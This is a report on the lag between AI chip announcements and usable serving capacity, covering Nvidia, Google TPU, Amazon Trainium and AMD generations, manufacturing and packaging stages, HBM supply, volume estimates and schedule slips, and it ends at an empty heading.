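# How long new AI chips take to become serving capacity, and what the delay means for AI forecasts

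## The steps from a chip announcement to a model in use

AI accelerators are chips built to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Designers release them in generations that each share one architecture, such as Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. A generation is announced when its name and planned date are first made public, and months or years pass before large numbers of people use models that run on it. In that time, several companies have to design the chip, manufacture it, join it to memory, build it into racks and install the racks in a building with enough electricity and cooling. Anyone who forecasts AI progress from computing power has to allow for this delay, because the numbers of chips announced, sold and serving users differ on any given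 date.

A chip's designer chooses when to announce it, so the announcement can come at different stages of the work. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described future racks of Rubin chips at a conference (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nvidia had not yet shipped Blackwell Ultra, the product due before Rubin. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, dates the first Blackwell Ultra shipments to mid-2025.

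### From a design to a finished chip

Designers set performance targets, work out the structure of the circuit, simulate it, and use specialised software to turn it into a physical layout for one particular manufacturing process. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, says this takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, based on conversations with people familiar with the process. It also reports that Google deployed its second TPU version 27 months after the first, and the next two versions at 15-month intervals. These gaps are only a rough guide to design time, because teams can work on two versions at once.

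TSMC, which manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, gives longer times. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that customers need two or three years to make full use of an advanced process, and that an approved product then takes another one to two years to ramp up. He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had reason to stress how slowly customers can switch. A designer that already works with TSMC probably needs less preparation. Still, Wei said on the same call that TSMC now begins work with customers at least two to three years ahead, so the design stage takes years.

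When the layout is ready, the manufacturer makes photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and runs a first batch of wafers. Engineers test the resulting samples, called first silicon, for faults. If a fault requires new masks, the manufacturer may have to repeat much of the production process. It also has to raise the yield, the share of parts that work well enough to sell. Yinug, an economist at the main US chip industry body, writes in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* that perfecting the process for a new chip, so that yield and output rise, takes around 24 weeks.

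Regular wafer production follows. A wafer is a disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, on which the factory builds many chips at once by depositing, patterning and etching layer after layer. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), this involves between 400 and 1,400 steps, depending on the product, and takes about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

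These figures are five years old and probably too low. SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials suppliers, estimated in *From Latency to Reaction* (2025) that factory cycle times had grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, as processes became more complex and quality checks tighter. Compounding that rate from 2021 to 2025 would turn 14 to 20 weeks into roughly 24 to 35. SEMI does not give a separate rate for advanced logic chips, so this calculation is too rough to use as an estimate, and it is safer to treat 14 to 20 weeks as a minimum.

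Once a wafer is finished, the manufacturer tests it and cuts it into individual dies, which takes one to four weeks in the model Epoch AI uses to estimate component demand. The dies then go to packaging. For most leading accelerators this means CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one unit. HBM is stacked memory placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. A Blackwell package holds two large dies and eight HBM stacks. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing together. The last tests include burn-in, in which technicians run the chip at extreme temperatures and voltages to expose weak parts.

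Other estimates for this back-end work are a little shorter. Yinug gives about six weeks, and the electronic components trade body ECIA gives four to eight, but both estimates cover chips in general, most of which have much simpler packages. Transport also adds time. When TSMC began making Blackwell wafers in Arizona, all its CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, so the wafers had to be sent there for packaging, as I-Connect007 reported.

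Epoch AI's central assumption is that the wafer leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold. Adding 14 to 20 weeks of wafer production gives 24 to 30 weeks, or around half a year, from blank wafer to saleable chip. Yinug's figure of up to 26 weeks from order to delivery falls within that range, but the sources overlap, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Epoch AI took its lag for logic dies partly from a report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, and the association's wafer times come from a report by the same two organizations.

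### From a finished chip to energised capacity

Nvidia's customers mostly buy Blackwell chips in rack-scale systems, which are cabinets of accelerators wired to act as one machine. The most common configuration, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. Huang said each rack of the Blackwell Ultra version has 600,000 components, draws 120 kilowatts and is liquid-cooled. With so many components, a shortage of even an ordinary part can delay a rack whose chips are finished. The first revenue shipment is the first delivery of complete systems that customers pay for. The generation reaches volume later, in the first quarter when it makes up at least half of the computing power its designer ships. The ramp is the rise in output between those two points.

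After delivery, the operator moves the racks into place, connects them to power, coolant and the network, and switches them on. Technicians then carry out acceptance testing, running the machines under heavy load to find failing chips, bad cables and leaks. Accelerators that have completed these steps count as energised capacity.

Operators rarely publish how long these steps take. Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* gives one of the few figures. LillyPod, a system of more than 1,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at the drug company Eli Lilly, took four months to assemble, which Nvidia presents as fast. It is hard to estimate the time for a much larger system from one small example. Grunewald and Phenicie mention a planned OpenAI and Oracle supercomputer with 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At a site that size, many crews would work at the same time, and the first halls would be in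 use while later ones were still empty.

Engineers also have to rewrite the programs that divide a model among chips and schedule its work, and the gains can be large. In its results for the quarter that ended in April 2026, NVIDIA credited a new release of its Dynamo software with raising the output of Blackwell GPUs by up to seven times when they run models. The first Blackwell chips had shipped more than a year earlier. The figure is a best case reported by the seller, but independent testers also find that performance keeps changing. *About InferenceX* explains that the research firm SemiAnalysis reruns its benchmark continually because fixed benchmarks quickly go out of date. An accelerator may therefore produce much less for users in its first month of service than it does a year later.

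Finally, the operator decides what the machines will do. Training new models, internal research and serving users all compete for the same energised accelerators.

### Which steps wait for which

For any single chip, the manufacturing steps run strictly in order. Much of the remaining work can go on beside them.

| Step | Typical duration | Source | What has to be ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A year or longer | Grunewald and Phenicie | Details of the manufacturing process |
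| Perfecting production of a new chip | About 24 weeks | Yinug | Layout and photomasks |
| Wafer production | 14–20 weeks in 2021, probably more now | Semiconductor Industry Association | Photomasks and free factory capacity |
| Wafer test and cutting | 1–4 weeks | Epoch AI | Finished wafers |
| Packaging, final assembly and test | About 8 weeks | Epoch AI | Tested dies and HBM |
| Rack assembly and delivery | No reliable general figure | – | Packaged chips and all other rack parts |
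| Installation | 4 months in one small case | NVIDIA | Racks, and a building with power and cooling |
| Power-up and acceptance tests | No reliable general figure | – | Installed racks |
| Software tuning | Open-ended | – | Early samples; continues during use |

Memory makers produce HBM while TSMC produces the processor dies, and the two are then packaged together. Software teams can start work using simulators and early samples. The most important parallel step is preparing the data center. Developers secure land, grid connections and cooling plant long before the racks exist, so capacity becomes available once both the racks and the site are ready and the racks have been installed and tested. If the racks are ready in March but the site has no power until July, a two-month slip in the racks would not delay the system, while each month's slip in the power connection would delay it by a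 month. If the site were ready first, the reverse would hold.

Chips arrive before power at some sites and after it at others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that chips sit in warehouses in places where the grid cannot power them. By contrast, Wei reported in January 2026 that cloud companies said they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck. His account is second-hand, comes from customers who were pressing for more wafers, and covers the largest and best-prepared buyers.

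TSMC starts new wafers continuously, so the half-year from wafer to chip delays the first deliveries but doesn't limit how fast they grow afterward. That growth depends on how many wafers, memory stacks and packages suppliers can produce each month. Increasing this capacity is slow because a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. Wei expected TSMC's planned investment of $52–56 billion in 2026 to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. In the near term, the company was relying on getting more output from its existing factories.

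### Serving a model and training one

A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights. To serve it, an operator loads the weights into the memory of one or more accelerators, which produce the model's output as tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. To produce each token, the chips read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Handling one user at a time would waste most of the hardware, so operators batch requests, and one pass through the weights produces a token for each user in the batch. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* reports that large batches give the most tokens per GPU but that each user's answer arrives more slowly. Serving capacity is the rate at which accelerators that have power and are assigned to users can produce a given model's output at an acceptable speed, so it depends on the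 model as well as on the chips.

During training, the accelerators work as one tightly connected machine, processing enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, typically for weeks. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the operator can arrange the work to keep the arithmetic units busy. The chips are free for other work when the run ends, whereas serving continues for as long as the model has users and needs more chips as demand grows. A company can therefore have enough new accelerators to train a model well before it has enough to offer that model to everyone who wants it.

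### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in power that a plain count of them means little. Analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, is to divide a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiply by the number of chips:

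H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of the H100)

One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Growth measured in H100-equivalents can differ considerably from growth in the number of chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of TPUs by Google's partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in units, to roughly 800,000, but doubled in computing power, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix had shifted towards more powerful chips.

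The main weakness of the H100-equivalent is that it counts only peak arithmetic. It leaves out memory size, memory speed and the links between chips, all of which serving depends on heavily. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so it can hold a larger model or more users' requests, yet the two chips count the same. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of findings from November 2026, reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. On those figures, a forecaster who used H100-equivalents to track this kind of serving would have missed more than two-fifths of the capacity at the end of the year.

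The database also does not show when chips start running. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, and cautions that they may take additional time to come online. For Nvidia, it works from reported revenue and estimated prices, so the dates follow sales. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. It does not subtract retired chips, though it expects that effect to be small. Epoch AI's own overview of the subject, citing the same dataset, describes Nvidia's share of this total as a share of computing capacity "in use", even though the dataset is meant to count delivered chips, which may not be running yet.

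## How long recent chip generations took to reach volume

In Nvidia's last two completed transitions, the new generation reached volume, meaning at least half of the computing power Nvidia shipped, soon after the first finished systems were delivered. The H100 probably took about one quarter, and Blackwell took one or two. The wait between announcement and first deliveries varied much more. Nvidia announced the A100 on the day it said the chip was shipping, but it named Rubin more than two years before any customer paid for a rack. A new generation takes longer still to make up most of the computing power installed in data centers, because it has to exceed the total from everything Nvidia sold before it.

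### Dates for five Nvidia chips

The shares used for this table come mainly from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute divides Nvidia's revenue among its chips. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October. The arithmetic for the entries marked "calculated" appears further down.

| Chip | Announcement | Launch | First revenue shipment | Volume | Half of Nvidia's installed base |
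|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | May 2020 | May or June 2020 | Before 2022; exact quarter unknown | Unknown |
| H100 | March 2022 | March 2022 | October 2022 | Probably the quarter ended January 2023 | By the end of 2023 (calculated) |
| B200/GB200 | March 2024 | March 2024 | Late 2024 | Quarter ended April 2025, possibly the one before | About the third quarter of 2025, for all Blackwell chips (calculated) |
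| GB300 | June 2024 | March 2025 | Mid-2025 | Quarter ended October 2025 | Mid- to late 2026 (calculated) |
| Vera Rubin | June 2024 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Not reached by 25 October 2026 | Not reached |

The GB300 pairs Blackwell Ultra GPUs with an Nvidia CPU. It shares Blackwell's architecture, so its row tracks a new product within an existing generation. Huang named both Blackwell Ultra and Rubin in June 2024, when he showed a roadmap at the Computex trade fair in Taipei.

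NVIDIA (2020) announced on 14 May 2020 that the A100 was in full production and shipping to customers worldwide, though Epoch AI puts the first shipments in June. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales start in 2022, when the A100 already dominated, so they don't show in which quarter the chip reached volume.

The first H100 systems reached the market in October 2022, when computer makers such as Dell and Lenovo planned to start selling them (NVIDIA, 2022). By January 2023, Nvidia was describing H100 revenue as "much higher than A100". The H100 probably made up more than half of the computing power in the AI chips Nvidia was selling by then, though the revenue comparison doesn't quite prove it, because Nvidia was also selling the A800, a version of the A100 for China. At the prices Epoch AI estimates, a dollar spent on H100s bought about 30% more peak 8-bit computing than a dollar spent on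 A100s, so the H100's share of computing power was higher than its share of revenue.

Customers could not use all of those chips immediately. At its conference in March 2023, Nvidia reported that Microsoft's H100 cloud service was still in private preview and that Meta had deployed its H100 machines for internal teams. By then the H100 had led Nvidia's sales for at least two months.

### How the starting date changes the answer

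The length of Rubin's delay depends heavily on the starting date. Nvidia began revenue shipments of Rubin racks in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. That was 26 months after Huang first named the generation, 17 months after the March 2025 conference where he promised the racks for the second half of 2026 (Fierce Sensors, *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra, Rubin roadmap plans at GTC*), and seven months after the formal launch in January 2026.

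The 26-month figure mostly reflects how early Nvidia now publishes its plans. Huang had business reasons to announce early, because customers need time to prepare buildings for hotter and heavier racks, and buyers who know what is coming may be less likely to turn to a competitor. In 2020, Nvidia didn't announce the A100 until it was ready. A forecaster who measured both the A100's and Rubin's lags from announcement would conclude that new chips now take two years longer to arrive, when most of that difference comes from Nvidia announcing Rubin earlier in its development.

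The wait for the first revenue shipment has varied much less when counted from a chip's launch than from the first mention of its name, so the launch date has been the better guide. The H100 took seven months from launch, Blackwell eight or nine, and Rubin seven. The GB300 took only three or four, as expected for an upgrade that reused most of an existing design. Three full generations are a small sample, though, and Nvidia could change its launch practices as it changed its announcements.

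Nvidia's phrase "full production" is a poor milestone because the company has used it at quite different stages. Nvidia used it for the A100 when the chip was shipping, and for the H100 in September 2022, a month before the first partner systems. Huang used it for Blackwell in March 2025, several months after the first deliveries. A forecaster can infer from the phrase that the factories are running, but can infer little about how many racks have reached customers.

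The measured delay also depends on the end point chosen. The H100 took about ten months to go from launch to volume, and Blackwell took about 13. By late October 2026, more than nine months after its launch, Rubin had not yet reached volume.

### Blackwell's and Rubin's shares of sales

Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, about 33% of Nvidia's data center revenue. In the next quarter it made up "nearly 70%" of data center compute revenue. The second percentage leaves out networking equipment, but that difference is far too small to explain the increase.

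This report defines volume by computing power, so these revenue shares need converting. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 cost roughly a third more than an H100 or H200 in 2024. Blackwell chips average about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A dollar spent on Blackwell chips therefore bought around 1.7 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Hopper chips.

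On these figures, Blackwell's 33% of revenue corresponded to about 46% of the computing power Nvidia shipped. Some of the remaining revenue came from the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip made for China, and accounting for this raises Blackwell's share to nearly half. Blackwell may therefore have reached volume in its first full quarter of sales, but Epoch AI's prices are uncertain enough that the true share could be above or below the threshold for volume. The same method gives Blackwell about four-fifths of the computing power shipped in the following quarter, which ended in April 2025, so that quarter is the safer date.

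Nvidia kept selling Hopper chips through late 2025. It had called the transition to Blackwell "nearly complete" in the April quarter, yet its sales of H100s and H200s rose the next quarter. Blackwell's share may not have fallen, because the US government had blocked exports of the H20, another Hopper chip, in April, and H20 sales had made up about 13% of compute revenue. But total supply includes both generations, so a forecast that drops the old one as soon as the new one reaches volume will count too few chips.

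The GB300 rose even faster than the first Blackwell products. Epoch AI estimates that it made up perhaps half of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and it reached two-thirds in the next quarter. If Blackwell as a whole still supplied at least four-fifths of the computing power Nvidia shipped, the GB300 passed half of that total in the quarter that ended in October. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's January 2026 release, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, attributes most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling to the B300, the GPU in the GB300. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the H100 had dropped below 10% of revenue.

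Rubin's first quarter of sales was larger in dollars but smaller as a share of data center revenue. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Rubin's part at $20 billion, or roughly 19%. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales in the previous quarter.

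Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had predicted in August that Rubin would be the fastest product ramp in the company's history. That is a fair description in dollars, since Rubin earned nearly twice as much in its first quarter as Blackwell had. It also earned more that quarter than Nvidia made from all its AI computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, when the H100 reached volume. But Nvidia's other sales have grown so much that $20 billion is no longer enough for a generation to dominate, and a new chip now has to reach a far higher output before it supplies half of what the company ships.

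Rubin had not reached volume by late October. To supply half of the computing power shipped on only 19% of the revenue, it would have needed to deliver more than four times as much computing power per dollar as the other chips. In March 2025, Huang promised that a Rubin rack would have 3.3 times the performance of a GB300 rack. Even if the two racks cost the same, Rubin would have supplied only about 43% of the computing power shipped. Rubin racks very probably cost more, since Nvidia's price per GPU rose from Hopper to Blackwell and again to Blackwell Ultra.

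It could do so soon. Nvidia expects $130 billion of revenue in the quarter that ends in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*. If data center products keep their present share, they will bring in about $121 billion. The amount of Rubin revenue needed to supply half of the computing power then depends on what a rack costs:

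| Price of a Rubin rack compared with a GB300 rack | Rubin revenue needed in the quarter |
|---|---|
| The same | About $28 billion |
| 50% higher | About $38 billion |
| Twice as high | About $46 billion |

Blackwell's revenue more than doubled between its first and second full quarters, from $11 billion to about $25 billion. If Rubin's revenue grew as fast, Rubin would reach volume by January 2027, unless its racks cost about twice as much as the GB300's. But doubling from $20 billion is harder than doubling from $11 billion, because suppliers have to provide many more chips, memory stacks and racks in the same three months. Rubin could plausibly reach volume in the quarter that ends in April 2027 instead.

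### Why the installed base changes later

The installed base is all the chips delivered so far that are still in use. A new generation can account for all current production and still be a small part of the base, just as most of a country's cars still run on petrol for years after dealers switch to selling electric ones. The AI chip base turns over faster than a country's cars because it is growing so quickly.

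Suppose Nvidia switches all its shipments to a new generation on one day, and that nobody retires any old chips. The old chips stop increasing in number, so the new generation holds half of the base when the total has doubled. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the base grows at the same rate, it doubles in

12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 9 months.

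The 2.5 figure measures growth in new deliveries, and the installed base can grow at a different rate for a while. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which would shorten the doubling time to about seven and a half months.

Real transitions are also less abrupt. If the new generation takes only a share *s* of shipments after the switch, and *s* is more than one half, it holds half of the base when the total has grown by a factor of *s* ÷ (*s* − ½). At 2.5-fold annual growth, the time required rises steeply as *s* falls:

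| Share of shipments going to the new generation | Growth needed in the base | Time to half of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 times | 9 months |
| 90% | 2.25 times | 11 months |
| 80% | 2.7 times | 13 months |
| 70% | 3.5 times | 16 months |

The calculation comes close to IFP's estimate for Blackwell. If Nvidia had switched completely to Blackwell at the start of 2025 and its base had then grown 2.5 times in a year, Blackwell would have held 60% of the base at the end of the year. IFP estimated 65%, counting only Blackwell and Hopper and using peak 8-bit performance. Most of the gap comes from faster growth, since IFP's figures imply that the combined base about tripled during 2025. At that pace, the base would have doubled in August, when Blackwell would have held about half of it.

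IFP's count assumes that Nvidia made only 160,000 H100s and H200s in 2025, which looks low because sales of those chips rose in the middle of the year. Two other counts avoid this assumption. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Using IFP's performance figures, Blackwell's share of the computing power is 63%. Epoch AI's model has 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells, which gives 57%. Adding A100s and the chips sold to China would lower both results by a few percentage points. All three counts put Blackwell above half by October, so the third quarter of 2025 is a fair estimate of when it passed half, about nine months after the first shipments.

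The H100 had probably passed half of installed computing power by the end of 2023, though the date is only rough. IFP estimates that 900,000 H100s and H800s (a version for China) were in place by then. Matching their peak 8-bit performance would take about 2.9 million A100s. Even at $10,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range, those would have cost about $29 billion, or two and a half times Nvidia's entire compute revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. The comparison with a single year's revenue is not conclusive, because Nvidia had been selling A100s since 2020.

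The GB300 began shipping in mid-2025 and made up between half and most of Nvidia's sales over the following year. The same formula suggests it will make up half of Nvidia's base in mid- to late 2026. If Rubin reaches volume in early 2027 and makes up at least four-fifths of shipments from then on, it will reach half of the base in late 2027 or early 2028, about three and a half years after Huang first named it. Rubin's share would include Rubin Ultra, an upgrade planned for the second half of 2027, because it belongs to the same generation.

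These figures all count chips delivered, but the largest working systems can change more slowly. In December 2025, Blackwell already made up most of the computing power Nvidia had delivered across the Hopper and Blackwell generations, but IFP found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, still relied mainly on Hopper. IFP also knew of no published model trained on Blackwell. The list probably exaggerates the delay, because companies do not document every cluster and may be slow to disclose the newest ones.

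### TPUs, Trainium and AMD

These definitions suit Nvidia, which announces a chip, sells it to other companies and reports the revenue. Google and Amazon design accelerators largely for their own data centers, and can use them before announcing them publicly.

Google previewed its TPUv5e to cloud customers in August 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that meaningful production had begun several months earlier and that the chip became dominant between about May and October. It therefore reached volume within about three months of the preview, and possibly before it. Google used to wait even longer to announce its chips. SemiAnalysis noted that the company once announced TPUs only when it was already deploying the next generation, so the lag from announcement to volume would be negative.

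TPU transitions also seem faster than Nvidia's. Epoch AI describes TPU production as switching from one chip to the next with little overlap, as when the TPUv6e replaced the v5e in late 2024. This may be partly because Google and its partner Broadcom have fewer customers to coordinate than Nvidia. The evidence is weak, though, because Google does not publish its TPU volumes and Epoch AI's estimates of the mix of TPU versions rely heavily on conversations with experts.

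Google has often run two lines of TPUs at once, one of cheaper chips suited to inference and one of larger chips suited to training. A chip can therefore replace all others in its line and still supply less than half of the computing power Google receives. The TPUv7 spread more slowly than the v5e. Production started in the second half of 2025, Google made the chip available that November, and Epoch AI expected most of the increase in volume to come in 2026.

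The Broadcom shipments described earlier help to date that increase. They averaged about 2.1 H100-equivalents per chip in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.5 in the third. A TPUv7 counts as 2.3 and older TPUs count as far less, so the v7 had very probably reached volume by the second quarter, two or three quarters after Google released it. The third-quarter average is above 2.3, so unless rounding explains the difference, Broadcom was already delivering a more powerful chip by then.

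Amazon's Trainium2 is harder to judge. Amazon launched it in late 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the company delivered about 300,000 that year. Amazon also delivered between 200,000 and 1 million older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, each with roughly 30% of a Trainium2's computing power. Even if it delivered 1 million of the older chips, Trainium2 made up half of the computing power of the Amazon-designed chips delivered in 2024, so it reached volume at about the time of its launch.

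The exact date deserves little weight because estimates of Amazon's volumes have been badly wrong before. Epoch AI first estimated a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed in February 2026 that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. Amazon made the next chip, Trainium3, generally available in December 2025 and reported two months later that customers were using it for production work, but it gave no numbers that would show when the chip reached volume.

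Like Nvidia, AMD sells to outside customers, and its recent record shows the limits of a share-based measure. Its MI325X, a version of the MI300X with more memory, came out in October 2024 to weak demand. Epoch AI estimates that it made up no more than 40% of AMD's AI GPU revenue in the second quarter of 2025, just before the MI350 series replaced it, so it probably never reached volume. The MI350, released in June 2025, probably accounted for most of AMD's AI GPU revenue in its first full quarter.

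By that measure, the MI350 ramped up faster than Blackwell. But Epoch AI estimates that AMD's AI GPU revenue was only $0.8–1.3 billion in the quarter before, so the MI350 had little to displace. Blackwell had to overtake a product selling tens of billions of dollars a quarter. The number of H100-equivalents delivered is more useful for comparing companies than the speed of the changeover.

### Slips and dates that were met

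Nvidia's published dates allow a short record of slips, the gaps between the date a company gave and what happened.

| Product | What Nvidia predicted | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 systems | Available from the third quarter of 2022 | First partner systems in October 2022 | Up to a month late |
| DGX H100, Nvidia's own server | Shipping in the first quarter of 2023 | Still "coming soon" to businesses in March 2023 | Barely met, if at all |
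| GB300 | Second half of 2025 | First shipments in mid-2025 | Met |
| Vera Rubin | Second half of 2026 | First revenue shipments in August 2026 | Met |
| Rubin's first-quarter share | About 20% of data center revenue | About 19% | Nearly met |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | – | Too early to tell |

An Nvidia executive quoted in CRN's *Nvidia GTC* promised that the H100 "and related systems" would be available from the third quarter. In September, Smith (2022) reported in *NVIDIA*, an article for the hardware site AnandTech, that the company would miss that date and that its own DGX servers would follow in early 2023. If the promise covered the DGX, those servers slipped by at least a quarter, a much longer delay than that of partner systems.

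Blackwell is not in the table because its problem was a design flaw that Nvidia had to fix during 2024, and comparing dates would reveal little about it. Rubin Ultra may yet be delayed too, because Kyber, the rack Nvidia designed for it, is reportedly running late.

Nvidia's record has improved since 2022, but its promises have also become easier to keep. It gave a single quarter for the H100 and half a year for both the GB300 and Rubin. Nvidia would still have kept its promise if it had named the third quarter of 2026 for Rubin, but not if it had named the first half, and outsiders can't know which date its engineers were aiming for.

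Rubin narrowly missed Kress's forecast of 20% of revenue because Nvidia sold more of everything else than it had expected. The forecast applied to an expected total of about $99 billion, so it implied Rubin sales of just under $20 billion, which is about what Rubin brought in.

AMD's MI350 entered volume production ahead of schedule. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi accelerators because demand was weak, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of related inventory. A company can ship a chip on time and still deliver far fewer than it planned, so first shipment dates don't show how many chips reached customers.

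This is the kind of shortfall that Nomura, a Japanese investment bank, now expects for Rubin. In November 2026 it moved some of the deliveries it had expected in late 2026 into early 2027, blaming component shortages that included poor yields of HBM4, the memory Rubin uses. EconoTimes gives the old and new estimates:

| Nomura's estimate | Before | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and Rubin Ultra units, 2026 | 2.02 million | 1.63 million | −19% |
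| NVL72 racks, 2026 | 62,000 | 60,000 | −3% |
| NVL72 racks, 2027 | 66,000 | 75,000 | +14% |
| NVL72 racks, both years | 128,000 | 135,000 | +5% |

The rack figures must include Blackwell, because 60,000 racks with 72 GPUs each would hold 4.3 million GPUs, far more than the 1.63 million Rubin units. Including Blackwell also explains why Nomura's rack total for 2026 barely changed when it cut its Rubin forecast by a fifth. If a unit is one GPU, the cut removes enough chips for about 5,400 racks, but the total falls by only 2,000. Nomura presumably expects Nvidia to fill most of the gap with Blackwell systems.

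Nomura is probably also counting Rubin chips at an earlier stage than Nvidia does when it books revenue. At the price of a GB300, which is probably too low for Rubin, $20 billion would buy about 460,000 GPUs. Nvidia would then have to sell almost 1.2 million more in the last two months of the year to reach 1.63 million. Nomura's estimate makes more sense as a count of chips leaving the packaging plants, and many of those chips would not reach customers in finished racks until 2027.

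Nomura's revision is one bank's forecast, and a delivery that slips from December to January falls in a new calendar year but is only a few weeks late. Nvidia's current quarter runs to the end of January, so racks delivered that month would still count towards it. If they slipped into February or March, April 2027 would become the more likely date for reaching volume.

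## Limits on packaging and memory supply

Nomura blames component shortages for Rubin's slower deliveries. Components were also short in 2023, when customers ordered far more H100s than Nvidia could supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that processor wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since then. Packaging was probably the tightest. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC could package only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. In early 2024, factories worldwide made about 155,000 wafers a month on the 3-nanometre (3 nm) and 5 nm processes, the most advanced then in volume production. The H100 is made on a version of the 5 nm process, and one such wafer yields more working H100 dies than fit on a packaging wafer, so about a tenth of that monthly output would have kept all of TSMC's packaging lines busy.

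### How CoWoS joins processors to memory

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is the order of assembly. TSMC bonds processor dies and HBM stacks to a wafer of interposers, then bonds the result to an organic substrate, as the study guide *From Sand to Superintelligence* explains. An interposer is a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries data between the chips mounted side by side on it. Ordinary package wiring is too coarse for this, because a single HBM4 stack has a connection 2,048 bits wide, twice as wide as the original HBM's.

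Each accelerator needs one interposer, so larger interposers mean fewer accelerators per wafer. The number often falls faster than interposer area grows, because larger rectangles leave more unused space around the edge of a round wafer.

Size also affects the choice of material. The older version, CoWoS-S, uses a single slab of silicon as the interposer. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) puts its practical limit at about 3.5 reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, roughly 860 square millimetres. Thin silicon is brittle, so larger slabs are hard to handle, and printing them takes more exposures that must line up exactly. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia adopted for Blackwell, uses an organic interposer with small silicon bridges where the wiring is densest, so packages can keep growing. By October 2026 TSMC was producing five-reticle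 packages in volume and developing versions of nine and 14 reticles, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call.

The switch to CoWoS-L slowed Blackwell, separately from the design fault that Nvidia had to fix. Most of TSMC's existing lines were for CoWoS-S, so the company had to build a new plant and convert old lines. Patel and colleagues expected this to make output rise unevenly. A forecaster who counts total packaging capacity can therefore overestimate how many chips of a new generation TSMC can package.

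### How memory makers stack HBM

An HBM4 stack has 12 to 16 memory dies on top of a base die, and tens of thousands of vertical conductors run through each layer. Rubin's package holds eight 12-die stacks, according to a press report that Parekh quotes in *AI*. That makes 96 memory dies for every two processor dies.

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply HBM in large volumes. A new supplier would need an advanced memory process and a reliable way to thin, align and join the dies, since one bad layer can ruin a stack. It would also have to pass chip designers' qualification tests. Even the established makers' schedules for HBM3E, the previous generation, changed during qualification.

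Demand for memory has grown faster than the number of accelerators because each accelerator carries more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so the same number of chips now needs 3.6 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Rubin also has 288 gigabytes, but it requires the newer HBM4.

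### What limited production in 2025

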